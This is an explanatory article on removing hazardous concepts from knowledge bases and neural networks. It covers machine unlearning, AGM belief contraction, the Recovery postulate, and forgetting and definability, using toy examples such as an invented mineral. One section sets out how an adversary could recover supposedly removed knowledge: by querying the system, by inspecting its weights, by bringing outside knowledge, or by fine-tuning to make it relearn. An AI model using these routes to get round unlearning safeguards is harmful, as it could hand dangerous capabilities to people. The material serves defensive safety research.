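# Removing hazardous concepts from knowledge bases and neural networks, and what guarantees exist against leakage

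## What it means to remove knowledge from an AI system

Knowledge removal means changing an AI system so that it no longer holds, or at least no longer reveals, a particular fact or concept. Researchers who work on neural networks call this machine unlearning. Logicians have studied a version of the same problem since the 1980s and call it contraction, the removal of a sentence from a body of beliefs. Both groups face the same difficulty because pieces of knowledge imply each other. A system that has lost a fact may still hold everything needed to infer it, and a person who wants the fact may already have part of it from another source. The *target* is the fact or concept to be removed. *Leakage* is the recovery of the target from what the system keeps or outputs, with or without help from other sources.

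### Why developers want it

Much of the current interest in removing knowledge comes from general-purpose AI, where a single model can summarise papers, write code and answer science questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that such systems can provide information about developing biological and chemical weapons, including expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. There is more evidence from actual use for cyberattacks. An AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It is harder to say how much the biological and chemical knowledge adds to the danger, because nobody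 has a good measure of how far material obstacles still hold people back.

Most of this knowledge also has legitimate uses, such as finding a hole in a program in order to patch it. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, or put a filter around it, but the knowledge stays in the model. The problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues point out that these models' safeguards are easier to remove and that developers cannot recall the models after release. Deletion looks attractive by comparison, because a model that truly lacks the knowledge cannot reveal it, whatever the user does. A May 2024 forerunner of their report suggested that unlearning could help remove capabilities useful for weapons and cyberattacks. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues quote that suggestion skeptically in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024).

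Unlearning research began because European data protection law gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and engineers wanted to honour such requests without retraining the whole model. In those cases the target is an identifiable set of records, but hazardous knowledge rarely corresponds to one.

### A store of facts and rules

The difficulty is easiest to see in a *knowledge base*, a store of explicit facts and rules from which a program, called the reasoner, draws conclusions. Each fact is a separate sentence, so anyone with permission to edit the store can delete one without changing the others.

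The store commits the reasoner to more than it lists, however. A set of sentences *entails* a further sentence when that sentence must be true if everything in the set is true. Logicians write Cn(A) for all the sentences that a set A entails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives three conditions that Cn must meet:

- A ⊆ Cn(A): a set entails each of its own members.
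- If A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B): adding sentences never destroys a conclusion.
- Cn(Cn(A)) = Cn(A): drawing conclusions from the conclusions yields nothing new.

In this example, a store K lists four facts, p, q, r and h, and two rules: "p and q give h" and "r gives h". The hazardous conclusion is h. In a harmless version, p is "Ada is Ben's mother", q is "Ben is Cleo's father", r is "Cleo is the daughter of Ada's only son", and h is "Ada is Cleo's grandmother".

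If someone deletes h from K because they consider it too dangerous to keep, the reasoner can still derive it from p and q when a user asks. Without p, it could use r instead. The deletion changes no answers, which follows from the three conditions. Call the edited store K′. Since K′ is a part of K, the second condition gives Cn(K′) ⊆ Cn(K). Conversely, K′ entails h, so every sentence of K, including h, lies in Cn(K′). The second condition then gives Cn(K) ⊆ Cn(Cn(K′)), and Cn(Cn(K′)) = Cn(K′) by the third condition. The two stores therefore have the same consequences.

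A *support* is a set of stored facts that together imply the target, but no longer do so if any one of them is removed. With the rules held fixed, the supports for h in K are {h}, {p, q} and {r}. Deleting h broke only the first. To get rid of the conclusion, an editor must remove at least one fact from every support. The facts removed form a deletion set, and there is usually more than one way to choose it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what remains should not imply the unwanted sentence, and nothing should be removed unnecessarily. The only exceptions are sentences that are true by logic alone, such as "h or not h", which no deletion can remove because even an empty store entails them.

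### Weights instead of sentences

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units and has no list to edit. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a *weight*. The network learns from examples, called its *training data*. In Bengio and colleagues' outline of the procedure, the network processes an example and makes a mistake, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the network does a little better. A *language model* is a network trained this way to predict how a text continues, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly.

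Each layer of the network turns the input it receives into a new pattern of activity, called an *internal representation*. In a network for images, the early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine those into faces or objects. The network learns these features during training.

Training also happens in stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples to give the model broad knowledge. *Fine-tuning* then trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change how it performs in some area, such as radiological images. It costs far less than pre-training, so many more people can afford it.

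Learning one fact shifts many of a neural network's weights, and each weight helps encode many facts. Bogen and colleagues first argue that nobody can cleanly locate one piece of information in a model's parameters and delete it, as one would delete a record from a database. Training data, however, are stored as separate documents, so a developer can remove some and train a new model on the rest.

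But a document is often the wrong thing to delete, because training also gives a model what Bogen and colleagues call latent information, patterns that span many documents and that no single one contains. Their example is a high-school chemistry curriculum, which contains no weapons but is enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules. Preventing that by deletion would mean removing school chemistry. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes knowledge, which can be as local as a single fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, sometimes from different fields and all harmless by themselves. This is the same problem as with p, q and h, except that nobody can list the supports in a trained model.

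The comparison is imperfect. If a knowledge base entails h, a complete reasoner with enough time will derive it. A network may combine p and q under one wording of a question but not another, so its failure to produce h is weaker evidence that h is gone than a reasoner's failure would be. *SoK* (2025), an overview of unlearning for language models, accordingly separates methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that only aim to keep it out of the answers.

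### What a guarantee has to state

The claim "we removed h" is too vague to check unless whoever makes it specifies what was removed, from whom it stays hidden, and what remains.

Even for the small store K, removing h could mean several things. It might mean that h is no longer in the list, which is true of K′ but worthless. It might also mean that the remaining sentences no longer entail h, or that the symbol h no longer appears anywhere in the store, including the rules, so that the reasoner cannot even state the conclusion. For a neural network, the possible meanings differ more. What is removed could be the influence of certain documents on the weights, the trace of a concept in the internal representations, or the ability to answer certain questions. Bogen and colleagues think that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from treating two of these as one. They argue that removing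 the effect of training data and suppressing content in the outputs are different goals, and that achieving either one does not secure the other.

A claim of removal must also specify what survives, because otherwise emptying the knowledge base or erasing the model would satisfy it. Bogen and colleagues observe that a toaster cannot design a bioweapon, but a toaster also lacks the abilities that make an AI system useful. Barez and colleagues define unlearning to require both that the system lose the knowledge or behaviour in a given set of examples and that its performance on unrelated tasks stay the same.

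Much depends on what counts as "unrelated". Suppose K also had the rule "p gives s", where s is useful and safe. An editor who deletes p to get rid of h also loses s, unless some other fact supports it. Deleting q instead would have kept both p and s. The same kind of loss occurs in practice when one piece of knowledge is useful for both attack and defence. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws in new settings, so a deletion meant to make the model safer could weaken one of its protections.

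### Four observers

The target should stay hidden from some people, and what they can recover depends on what they can do. For example, suppose the editor removes h, p and r from K, so that only q and the two rules remain. This store no longer entails h.

Someone who can only ask questions gets no confirmation of h, because there is no derivation for the reasoner to find. Security researchers call this black-box access, meaning that a user can send prompts and read answers but can't inspect the system's internals. Ordinary users of commercial chatbots have this kind of access. K and K′ looked identical under the same conditions, because a questioner can learn what a store entails but not which sentences it contains.

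Someone who can read the store won't find h among the facts either, but will find rules stating that h follows from p and q together, or from r alone, and so will know what to look for. A questioner could learn the same by asking about the rules, if the reasoner answers such questions. For a neural network, reading means inspecting the weights and internal representations, which is called white-box access. Every open-weight release gives everyone this access.

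The third observer has *outside knowledge*, which is anything they know from other sources. If they have learned p in a library, they need only q and the first rule to derive h. The edited store supplies both, so it leaks h without entailing it. Bogen and colleagues describe the same kind of leak from a model retrained without one person's data. A user enters that person's address and some demographic details, and the model's answer reveals the state of the person's health because the model has learned from the records of many similar people. They also describe a user who already has most of a dangerous recipe and needs a model only for one innocuous missing step.

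Another kind of observer can train the model further. The equivalent in a knowledge base is write permission, which lets an observer restore p and so recover h immediately. In a network, the risk from fine-tuning is *relearning*, the return of removed knowledge after a little further training. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can attempt this, as can customers of a company that offers fine-tuning as a service.

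The literature sorts these observers mostly by access. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, grades access as black-box, gray-box or white-box. White-box access covers weights, gradients (the signals that guide changes to the weights) and activations. For memorised personal data, the survey classes relearning as gray-box. According to the survey, most published evaluations assume a black-box adversary, and that assumption is too mild for most real deployments. Barez and colleagues list prompting, analysis of the model's internals and fine-tuning on a few examples as routes to supposedly unlearned knowledge. These routes match three of the four observers here.

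Such lists omit outside knowledge because it is not a level of access. A person can bring it to a chat window or to a full set of weights. Levels of access have some order because anyone who holds the weights can also run the model and question it. Protection against someone with the weights therefore also covers someone who can only ask questions, provided both start with the same knowledge. Outside knowledge has no such upper limit. In the extreme case, a person already knows h, and no deletion has any effect against them. A guarantee that covers outside knowledge therefore means little until it specifies which outside knowledge it allows for.

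## Deleting a fact that other facts imply

The store K consists of the facts F = {p, q, r, h} and a set R of two rules. An editor who may delete facts but not rules has to delete at least one fact from each of the supports {h}, {p, q} and {r}. The only minimal deletion sets are {h, p, r}, which leaves q in the store, and {h, q, r}, which leaves p.

Breaking every support is sufficient as well as necessary. If the remaining facts still implied h, the editor could remove them one at a time, keeping only those needed to derive h. The facts left would form a support that the deletion had not broken.

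In this example, removing h always means losing harmless facts too, because the editor must delete r and either p or q. The same happens whenever h follows from other facts that are harmless by themselves, since at least one of them must be deleted. Logic does not determine which. If h had ten separate supports of two facts each, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal deletion sets. All would remove h, but they could differ greatly in which other facts they preserve.

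Holding the rules fixed is common in work on ontologies, which are knowledge bases that describe the concepts of some field. Baader, Kriegel and colleagues (2018), in *Repairing Description Logic Ontologies by Weakening Axioms*, divide an ontology into a static part, which nobody may change, and a refutable part, which can be changed. The static part might be rules that experts wrote by hand, and the refutable part might be data that a program collected. In a privacy setting, the static part could be whatever the public already knows, since deleting that would hide nothing. If the static part entails the target by itself, no deletion from the refutable part can remove the target.

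An editor also cannot find the dangerous facts by inspecting them one at a time. In *Safe Reasoning Over Ontologies*, Grabarnik and Kershenbaum (2009) give three statements about sets: A is the overlap of B and C; A is a part of D; E is the overlap of B, C and D. Together they imply that A is a part of E, but no two of them do. If that conclusion is sensitive, a store can safely hold any two of the statements but not all three. They therefore define a store as safe when no sensitive fact follows from it. If several facts are sensitive, the editor has to remove at least one fact from every support of each. They note that listing all the supports is impractical in general but feasible for stores whose rules have the simple form "these facts together give that one", like the two rules in R.

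### The AGM theory

Logicians have a general theory of such removals, called AGM after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who founded it in their 1985 paper *On the logic of theory change*. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked on changes in legal codes, where a repealed provision may still follow from the ones that remain.

AGM operates on a *belief set*, a set of sentences that already contains everything it entails. Let T be the belief set of the running example, that is, all the consequences of F and R. To keep the rules fixed, one can count them as part of the logic, so that "entails" means "entails with the help of R". The three conditions on Cn still hold. T ÷ h stands for the result of contracting T by h, and T + h for the result of adding h and drawing all the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six basic postulates:

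- Closure, T ÷ h = Cn(T ÷ h): the result contains all its own consequences.
- Success, if h ∉ Cn(∅) then h ∉ Cn(T ÷ h): the result does not imply h, unless h is true by logic alone.
- Inclusion, T ÷ h ⊆ T: contraction adds nothing.
- Vacuity, if h ∉ Cn(T) then T ÷ h = T: if h did not follow in the first place, nothing changes.
- Extensionality, if (h ↔ g) ∈ Cn(∅) then T ÷ h = T ÷ g: rewording the target makes no difference.
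- Recovery, T ⊆ (T ÷ h) + h: adding h back restores everything.

The 1985 paper also gives a method for carrying out a contraction, called *partial meet contraction*. It uses the *remainders*, the subsets that do not imply h but would if any one of the missing sentences were put back. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the result is the set of sentences they all share. The method also works on a plain list of facts, where it is easier to follow. Removing each of the two minimal deletion sets from F leaves the remainders {p} and {q}. An editor who picks only {p} keeps p, but one who cannot decide and picks both loses p and q, because the two remainders share nothing.

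For belief sets, an operation satisfies all six postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction. Anyone who accepts the postulates is therefore committed to some method of selecting remainders, but can choose the method.

Gärdenfors proposed choosing which belief to give up by using a ranking he called epistemic entrenchment. Beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value are given up first, so a law of nature is normally kept over a single observation. If p were used in a hundred useful derivations and q in none, q would be deleted. An editor of hazardous material can use such a ranking to limit the loss of useful knowledge, but it doesn't reflect which of the two facts an outsider is more likely to know already.

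### Kernels and faulty circuits

Sven Ove Hansson defined a contraction operation in 1994 that works directly on supports, which he called kernels. An *incision function* selects at least one sentence from each kernel, and the editor deletes the selected sentences (Wassermann 2000, *Local Diagnosis*). For F, the incision must contain h, r, and at least one of p and q. It may contain both, though one is enough. Every partial meet contraction of a list of facts is a kernel contraction, but some kernel contractions delete facts in ways that no selection of remainders would, so kernel contraction is the more general operation on such lists.

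Computer scientists had already studied the same problem in faulty machines. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), Reiter asked which components of a system must be faulty when an observation contradicts the description of how the system should behave. Wassermann illustrates this with a small circuit. An inverter turns input C into its opposite, and an OR gate turns on the final output F if either the inverter's output or a third gate's output is on. Someone observes that C and F are both off. If the inverter worked, its output would be on, and if the OR gate worked too, F would be on. The two components cannot both be working, so Reiter's method gives two diagnoses, a bad inverter or a bad OR gate.

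In Reiter's account of diagnosis, a conflict set is a group of components that cannot all be working, and a *hitting set* contains at least one member of every conflict set. A diagnosis is a minimal hitting set for the minimal conflict sets. Deletion has the same structure, except that each conflict set is a group of facts that cannot all be kept. Wassermann shows that Reiter's minimal hitting sets correspond to the minimal incisions in Hansson's construction, so an editor can use diagnosis algorithms to find which facts to delete.

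### The recovery postulate

Recovery is the most debated of the six postulates and the most important for hazardous content. It requires that adding h back to the contracted set restore every former belief x, so the contracted set must still contain "if h then x" for each x. This is because x follows from the contracted set together with h exactly when "if h then x" follows from the contracted set alone, and by Closure the set contains everything that follows from it.

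The conditionals survive because they do not help derive h. Suppose that some remainder of T lacked "if h then x". A remainder is as large as it can be without implying h, so adding the conditional would make it imply h. The remainder alone would then imply "if (if h then x), then h". In classical logic that sentence is equivalent to h, so the remainder would already imply h, which contradicts its definition. Every remainder of a belief set therefore contains all these conditionals, and so does the intersection of any selection of remainders.

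This is attractive for someone correcting a mistake, because sentences that contributed nothing to the unwanted conclusion stay, and a single addition undoes the correction if it turns out to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a person who loses the belief that she has a dollar in her pocket, regains it, and seems to be back where she started.

This is a serious leak for hazardous content. Suppose the editor contracts T by h and chooses to keep p. The result contains p, "if h then q" and "if h then r". The fixed rules give "if r then h" and, together with p, "if q then h". So h, q and r are now equivalent, and anyone who learns one of them can derive the other two from the store. In the family version, a person told only that Ada is Cleo's grandmother could derive that Ben is Cleo's father, although Ada might just as well have been her grandmother through a daughter.

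A user can recover deleted beliefs without even learning h. Inclusion and Recovery together give (T ÷ h) + h = T, so the store holds "if h then x" for exactly those sentences x that belonged to T before the deletion. Someone who guesses that h was the target can ask whether q would be true if h were, and learn from the answer whether q was in T. By repeating the question for other sentences, they can reconstruct as much of T as they want.

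Philosophers objected to Recovery long before anyone applied it to dangerous knowledge. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a man believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. When he gives up the belief that George is a criminal, he must also give up the belief that George is a mass murderer. He then learns that George is a shoplifter and therefore a criminal, so Recovery requires him to believe again that George is a mass murderer.

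The pattern fits hazardous knowledge well, because the target may be a vague claim that a more precise one implies. Suppose a store contains the fact that two invented powders, A and B, glow when mixed, and the editor contracts by "some pair of powders glows". The precise fact has to go too, but Recovery requires the store to keep "if some pair glows, A and B do". A user who sees the unrelated powders C and D glow can then derive the fact about A and B.

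Recovery is hard to avoid when working with belief sets. A condition called Core-retainment looks weaker, since it only requires that every sentence the editor gives up contributed in some way to implying the target. On belief sets, however, operations that satisfy Core-retainment also satisfy Recovery. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied an operation called severe withdrawal, which avoids Recovery but links unrelated beliefs. For any two beliefs that are not logical truths, contracting by at least one of them removes the other. For example, if a scholar can give up her belief about where her car is and still believe that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then she cannot give up her belief about Shakespeare without also losing the one about her car. According to the encyclopedia, as revised in July 2026, nobody has yet found a plausible contraction of belief sets that violates Recovery.

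### Finite lists of facts

A program stores its facts as a finite list, which logicians call a *belief base*, and Recovery can fail for such a list. If the editor deletes {h, q, r} from F, only {p} remains. Adding h back gives {p, h}, from which neither q nor r follows. The sentence "if h then q" was never on the list. It was in T only because q was, so deleting q removed it too. In the encyclopedia's example, someone believes that a coin was tossed and that it landed heads. Removing the belief that it was tossed also removes the belief that it landed heads. Adding back the belief about the toss restores the belief about heads in a belief set, but not in a base that lists the two beliefs separately.

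But a base does not guarantee that Recovery fails. Suppose the store also listed "if h then q" as a separate entry, perhaps because someone had written a definition in the form "h if and only if ...". By the argument given above for remainders, such a conditional is never needed to derive h. It therefore belongs to no support and no minimal deletion set, so it stays in the store, and anyone who learns h can use it to derive q. An editor who wants a clean deletion has to look for these conditionals separately and can't remove any that are among the fixed rules.

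Another drawback of bases is that the result depends on how the list is written. The lists {a, b} and {a, "a if and only if b"} have the same consequences, but removing a from the first leaves b, while removing it from the second leaves only the statement that a and b are either both true or both false. Baader and Wassermann (2024), in *Contractions Based on Optimal Repairs*, criticize base contraction for this dependence on wording and for tending to remove more consequences than necessary. Belief sets avoid both problems, but in logics richer than propositional logic the contracted set may have no finite representation, so a program could not store it.

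### The cost of losing as little as possible

Finding one minimal deletion set is easy if the reasoner is fast. The editor starts with an empty store and adds the facts one at a time, skipping any fact that would make the store imply h. Taking the facts of F in the order p, q, r, h leaves {p}, and starting with q leaves {q}. The editor calls the reasoner once per fact and can protect the most valuable facts by putting them first.

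A minimal deletion set can still be much larger than the smallest one. Suppose a fact c implies h when combined with any one of a hundred other facts. Deleting c alone is enough to remove h. But an editor who considers the facts one at a time, keeping each one unless it would make h derivable, will keep c if it comes first and then have to delete all hundred of the others. That larger set is also minimal, because restoring any one of them would bring h back.

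Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2002), in *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views*, worked out how hard it is to limit the damage when deleting a row from a database view. A *view* is a table that a query computes from the stored tables. To remove a row from a view, you have to delete stored rows until the query no longer produces it. They call a support for the row a *witness*. They measure the damage in two ways, by the number of stored rows deleted and by the number of other rows that vanish from the view.

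One example from Buneman and colleagues has a table of users and their groups, a table of groups and their files, and a view showing which user can open which file. Suppose Ada can open a file through five groups. To end her access, an administrator must remove either Ada or the file from each group, so the minimum is five deletions. But removing Ada from a group may also cut off her access to other files, and removing the file may cut off other members' access to it. Buneman and colleagues prove that deciding whether the administrator can avoid all such side effects is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all inputs, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

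The proof turns logic puzzles into access problems. In each puzzle, variables must be set to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. Each group stands for a variable: taking Ada out of the group sets it to true, and taking the file out sets it to false. The condition "at least one of x, y and z is true" becomes another user in those three groups who must keep access to the file, which he does if it stays in at least one of them. The condition "at least one of x, y and z is false" becomes another file, shared with those three groups, that Ada must still be able to open. A deletion with no side effects is then a solution to the puzzle, so a fast way to find such deletions would also solve the puzzles quickly.

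Finding the deletion that removes the fewest rows also becomes hard when queries combine many tables. Buneman and colleagues show that, in general, it is as hard as *set cover*, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible. A simple greedy method finds a deletion that exceeds the smallest by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, and under a standard assumption no fast method does substantially better. The smallest deletion is easy to find if the tables form a chain in which only neighbours share columns. Each support is then a path from one end of the chain to the other, and fast algorithms exist for blocking all the paths by removing as few points as possible.

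These are worst cases. Most real joins use keys, which are columns that identify each row uniquely, and for these joins an administrator can quickly check whether a deletion without side effects exists. Grabarnik and Kershenbaum reduce their search for the largest safe store to an NP-complete problem, but they expect it to be manageable in many cases of interest. The main difficulty is keeping losses down, so an editor who accepts some unnecessary losses can remove h with the one-at-a-time procedure.

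### Weakening a statement instead of deleting it

Deleting a whole statement can remove correct information when only part of the statement is harmful. Baader and colleagues (2018) give an example of an ontology with two statements, or *axioms*. The first is that every professor is employed by a university and enrolled at a university. The second is that everyone enrolled at a university is a student. Together they wrongly imply that professors are students. Deleting the first axiom would remove this error, but also the correct information about who employs professors. It is better to replace that axiom with a weaker one, that every professor is employed by a university. Baader and colleagues call this a gentle repair.

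Weakening a statement needs more care than deleting it, because weakening can create new supports. Suppose a store contains "Ada is a member and a donor" and "every donor is a member", and the target is "Ada is a member". The only support is the statement about Ada. An editor might weaken it to "Ada is a donor", which does not imply the target by itself but does when combined with "every donor is a member". Deletion cannot create new supports, since any support in the smaller store was already a support in the larger one. Baader and colleagues found that an earlier published method did not account for this problem and so did not always remove the unwanted conclusion. They repeat the procedure until the target no longer follows, which takes at most exponentially many rounds in the number of refutable axioms.

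When editors can weaken axioms, the natural aim is to keep as many consequences as possible. Baader and colleagues call a repair *optimal* if no other repair keeps all of its consequences and some more besides. An optimal repair may not exist when weakening is allowed, although a best result in the corresponding sense always exists when editors may only delete axioms.

The counterexample can be restated with family relations. Suppose two fixed rules state that every noble has a noble parent and that anyone with a noble parent is noble. The store's only fact is that Ada is noble, which is also the fact to delete. The original store implies that Ada has a parent, a grandparent, and so on for any number of generations. A repair can keep statements of this kind as long as it does not imply that any of the ancestors is noble, because the second rule would then make Ada noble. But a finite store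 can only include finitely many such statements. If its longest statement gives Ada a line of ten ancestors, a store with a line of eleven would keep strictly more and still not imply that she is noble. Every repair can be improved in this way, so no repair is optimal.

Part of the problem is that the store can only describe named people. If it could include an unnamed person x, two facts would be enough: x is a parent of Ada, and x is a parent of x. No real person is their own parent, but these facts give Ada a line of ancestors of every length without making her noble. Data sets with such unnamed individuals are called quantified ABoxes (an ABox is the part of an ontology that holds facts about individuals). *Optimal ABox Repair w.r.t. Static EL TBoxes* (Baader, Koopmann and colleagues, 2022) covers how to get from quantified ABoxes back to ordinary data when the data may contain errors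 and the rules stay fixed.

Baader and Wassermann connect repair to the AGM theory by using optimal repairs as the remainders in partial meet contraction. Their framework includes the contraction of belief sets as a special case, so it also has the leak through Recovery. The conditional "if h then r" is a weakened form of r, so in a logic that can express it, a repair that keeps as much as possible will keep that conditional. Anyone who then learns h can infer r. The description logic of the noble-family example cannot state a conditional between two facts about particular people, but an editor using a more expressive language would have to give up some consequences deliberately to prevent this leak.

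### The guarantee

Whichever method the editor uses, the guarantee has the same form. If F′ is the set of facts that remain, it is

h ∉ Cn(R ∪ F′),

that is, h does not follow from the remaining facts under the stated rules. Checking this takes a single query to a complete reasoner, however the editor arrived at F′. In the description logic that Baader and colleagues use for their examples, the check runs in polynomial time, even though finding the least costly deletion may not. No series of questions can make a sound reasoner derive h from F′ and R, and neither can a person who reads the whole store and reasons only from what is in it. The store does not assert that h is false either, since contraction leaves the question open.

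The guarantee depends on the rules as well as the facts. After the editor deletes {h, q, r}, the store {p} is safe under R. If someone later adds the rule "p gives h", the store entails h even though its facts have not changed. A reader who knows that rule, or who knows q from another source, can derive h even if nobody adds the rule to the store.

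## Removing a concept from the vocabulary of a knowledge base

An editor can remove the symbol h itself from both the facts and the rules, instead of deleting facts until h no longer follows. Nobody can then state the conclusion in the knowledge base's language. Researchers in knowledge representation call this operation *forgetting*. Eiter and Kern-Isberner, in *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective*, warn against confusing it with contraction. In their example of a knowledge base about food and drink, contracting by "white wine goes well with fish" removes that statement but leaves the knowledge base able to describe white wine, whereas forgetting "white wine" removes the term from the vocabulary.

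Contraction kept the rules "p and q give h" and "r gives h" in the store K and gave up r and either p or q, whereas forgetting h keeps p, q and r and gives up both rules. In the family version, the edited store still contains the facts that Ada is Ben's mother and Ben is Cleo's father, but nothing that connects them with grandmothers. This is poor protection, because every reader knows what a grandmother is and can supply the missing rule. Forgetting would protect more if the facts were common knowledge and few readers knew the rules.

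### How forgetting works

George Boole described the operation for propositional logic in 1854, and Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter developed it for AI in 1994. Let T be a single sentence that joins everything in the store with "and". Write T[h/true] for the sentence that results from putting "true" in place of h throughout T, and T[h/false] for the one that results from putting "false". Then

forget(T, h) = T[h/true] ∨ T[h/false].

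The new store states that T holds for at least one of the two values of h, and leaves open which.

The result, forget(T, h), does not contain h, since neither T[h/true] nor T[h/false] does. It adds no consequences to those of T. Whenever T is true, one of these two formulas is true, depending on the value of h, so T entails forget(T, h) and everything that follows from it. Forgetting also keeps every consequence of T that does not contain h. If T entails such a sentence x, the entailment holds whichever value h has, and x does not depend on h, so T[h/true] and T[h/false] each entail x. Their disjunction, forget(T, h), therefore entails x too.

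For example, suppose a knowledge base describes an invented mineral called zorite. Let h be "the sample is zorite", p "the sample is blue", q "the sample is magnetic" and d "the sample glows in water". The knowledge base contains two sentences, "h if and only if p and q" and "h implies d".

- With "true" for h, the first sentence becomes "p and q" and the second becomes "d". So T[h/true] is "p and q and d".
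- With "false" for h, the first sentence becomes "not both p and q", and the second is true whatever d is. So T[h/false] is "not both p and q".
- The disjunction is "either p, q and d all hold, or p and q do not both hold". This is equivalent to "p and q imply d".

The editor has removed the word "zorite", but the knowledge base still contains the statement that blue magnetic samples glow in water. If the glow is the dangerous part, removing the word has not hidden it.

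Forgetting h keeps the sentence "p and q imply d" by design, because the sentence follows from T and does not mention h. Delgrande's *Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting* defines forgetting as the set of consequences that the remaining vocabulary can express. Eiter and Kern-Isberner take from his account that a store should lose the ability to express information about the forgotten subject, but not the information itself. That suits someone who wants to simplify a large store. Jung and Knorr (2025) also list information hiding among the uses, because forgetting a private vocabulary leaves as much information as possible about everything else. Forgetting can hide a secret that lies in the private words, such as a code name, but not a regularity that other words can describe.

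A second way to compute the result makes it easier to predict what will survive. It joins each rule that concludes h to each rule that starts from h. In the zorite store, "p and q give h" and "h gives d" combine into "p and q give d". K has no rule that starts from h, so its two rules disappear. Forgetting a symbol therefore removes the last step of a chain of reasoning that ends in it, but a chain that passes through it still reaches the same conclusion.

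Preserving the inferences that relied on a removed concept h can make the knowledge base longer. Ten rules that conclude h and ten that start from it can produce a hundred new ones. Eiter and Kern-Isberner explain why repeated forgetting must sometimes cause exponential growth, unless P = NP. Forgetting every symbol in turn leaves only "true" or "false", which shows whether the original sentences were consistent. If the knowledge base stayed small throughout, this would solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

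An editor can also forget a person's name. Delgrande's method replaces the name with "someone", so "Ada is Ben's mother" and "Ada plays the violin" become "someone is Ben's mother and plays the violin". Every consequence that does not mention Ada stays, so a reader who already knows that Ada is Ben's mother can infer that she plays the violin. Lin and Reiter also covered forgetting a single fact. If the knowledge base states that everyone is a student and the editor forgets whether John is one, the result is "everyone other than John is a student". This leaves open whether John is a student, but it also shows every reader whom the editor wanted to protect.

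### When a concept survives the loss of its name

In the zorite store, "blue and magnetic" picks out the same samples as the forgotten word. A theory T *explicitly defines* h if T entails "h if and only if χ" for some formula χ that does not contain h. T *implicitly defines* h if any two situations that satisfy T and agree on the rest of the vocabulary also agree on h.

If h is explicitly defined, it is also implicitly defined. In 1953 the logician Evert Beth proved the converse for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". If the remaining vocabulary fully determines a concept, some formula in that vocabulary defines it.

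Beth's theorem provides a test for whether the remaining vocabulary can still express a concept after its name is removed. The editor copies the knowledge base T, replacing only the concept's symbol h with a new symbol h′, and uses a reasoner to check whether T and the copy together entail "h if and only if h′". If they do, h is definable from the other symbols.

In propositional logic, the two halves of the forgetting formula can also be used to test whether h is definable in the remaining vocabulary. T[h/true] describes the situations in which T allows h to be true, and T[h/false] describes those in which T allows h to be false. If no situation satisfies both, h is definable and T[h/true] is a definition. For zorite, the halves are "p and q and d" and "not both p and q", which cannot hold together. The definition is therefore "p and q and d", which shortens to "p and q" because p and q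 together imply d in this store.

Forgetting a definable concept is completely reversible. Suppose T defines h as χ. Replacing h with χ throughout T gives a sentence that follows from T and does not mention h, so it remains after h is forgotten. Adding "h if and only if χ" then recovers all of T. Even without the word, a reader can still use the concept by describing it, as a user might describe a tiger to a system that lacks the word "tiger".

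The definition may not appear anywhere as a sentence. Jung and Knorr give an ontology that consists of five statements:

- Parents are exactly those who have a child.
- Parents are exactly the fathers and the mothers.
- Every father is a man.
- Every mother is a woman.
- No man is a woman.

None of these defines "mother" on its own. But a woman with a child is a parent, so she is a father or a mother, and she can't be a father because fathers are men. "Woman who has a child" therefore defines "mother", and an editor who removes only the word "mother" from the vocabulary leaves the concept fully expressible.

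Suppose the editor also forgets "woman". "Mother" can still be defined as "someone who has a child and is not a man" or "a parent who is not a father". Each definition combines one of the words "woman", "man" and "father" with either "child" or "parent". To block every definition, the editor has to forget all of the first three words or both of the last two. This is similar to choosing between deletion sets, with definitions in place of supports.

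Both options lose harmless knowledge. Forgetting "woman", "man" and "father" removes from the ontology the fact that fathers are men, and forgetting "child" and "parent" removes the fact that fathers have children. The same dilemma arises for any definable concept, because the concept remains expressible until the editor removes enough of the vocabulary that defines it, and removing those words also loses whatever else they were used to state.

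A concept is definable only if the other terms determine in every case whether it holds, so a concept that is not definable can still leak in some cases. The two rules of K give conditions under which h holds but none under which it fails, so h might hold even if p, q and r are all false. The remaining vocabulary therefore does not define h, but anyone who knows p, q and the first rule can still derive it.

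### Ontologies and uniform interpolants

Most ontologies use *description logics*, fragments of first-order logic that are less expressive so that reasoning stays manageable. A description logic has names for concepts, such as "woman", and for relations between two things, called roles, such as "has child". The basic logic ALC combines these using "and", "or" and "not", and phrases of the form "has some child who is a doctor" and "has only children who are doctors". The smaller logic EL allows only "and" and the "some" phrases. An ontology is a finite list of statements that everything of one kind is also of another.

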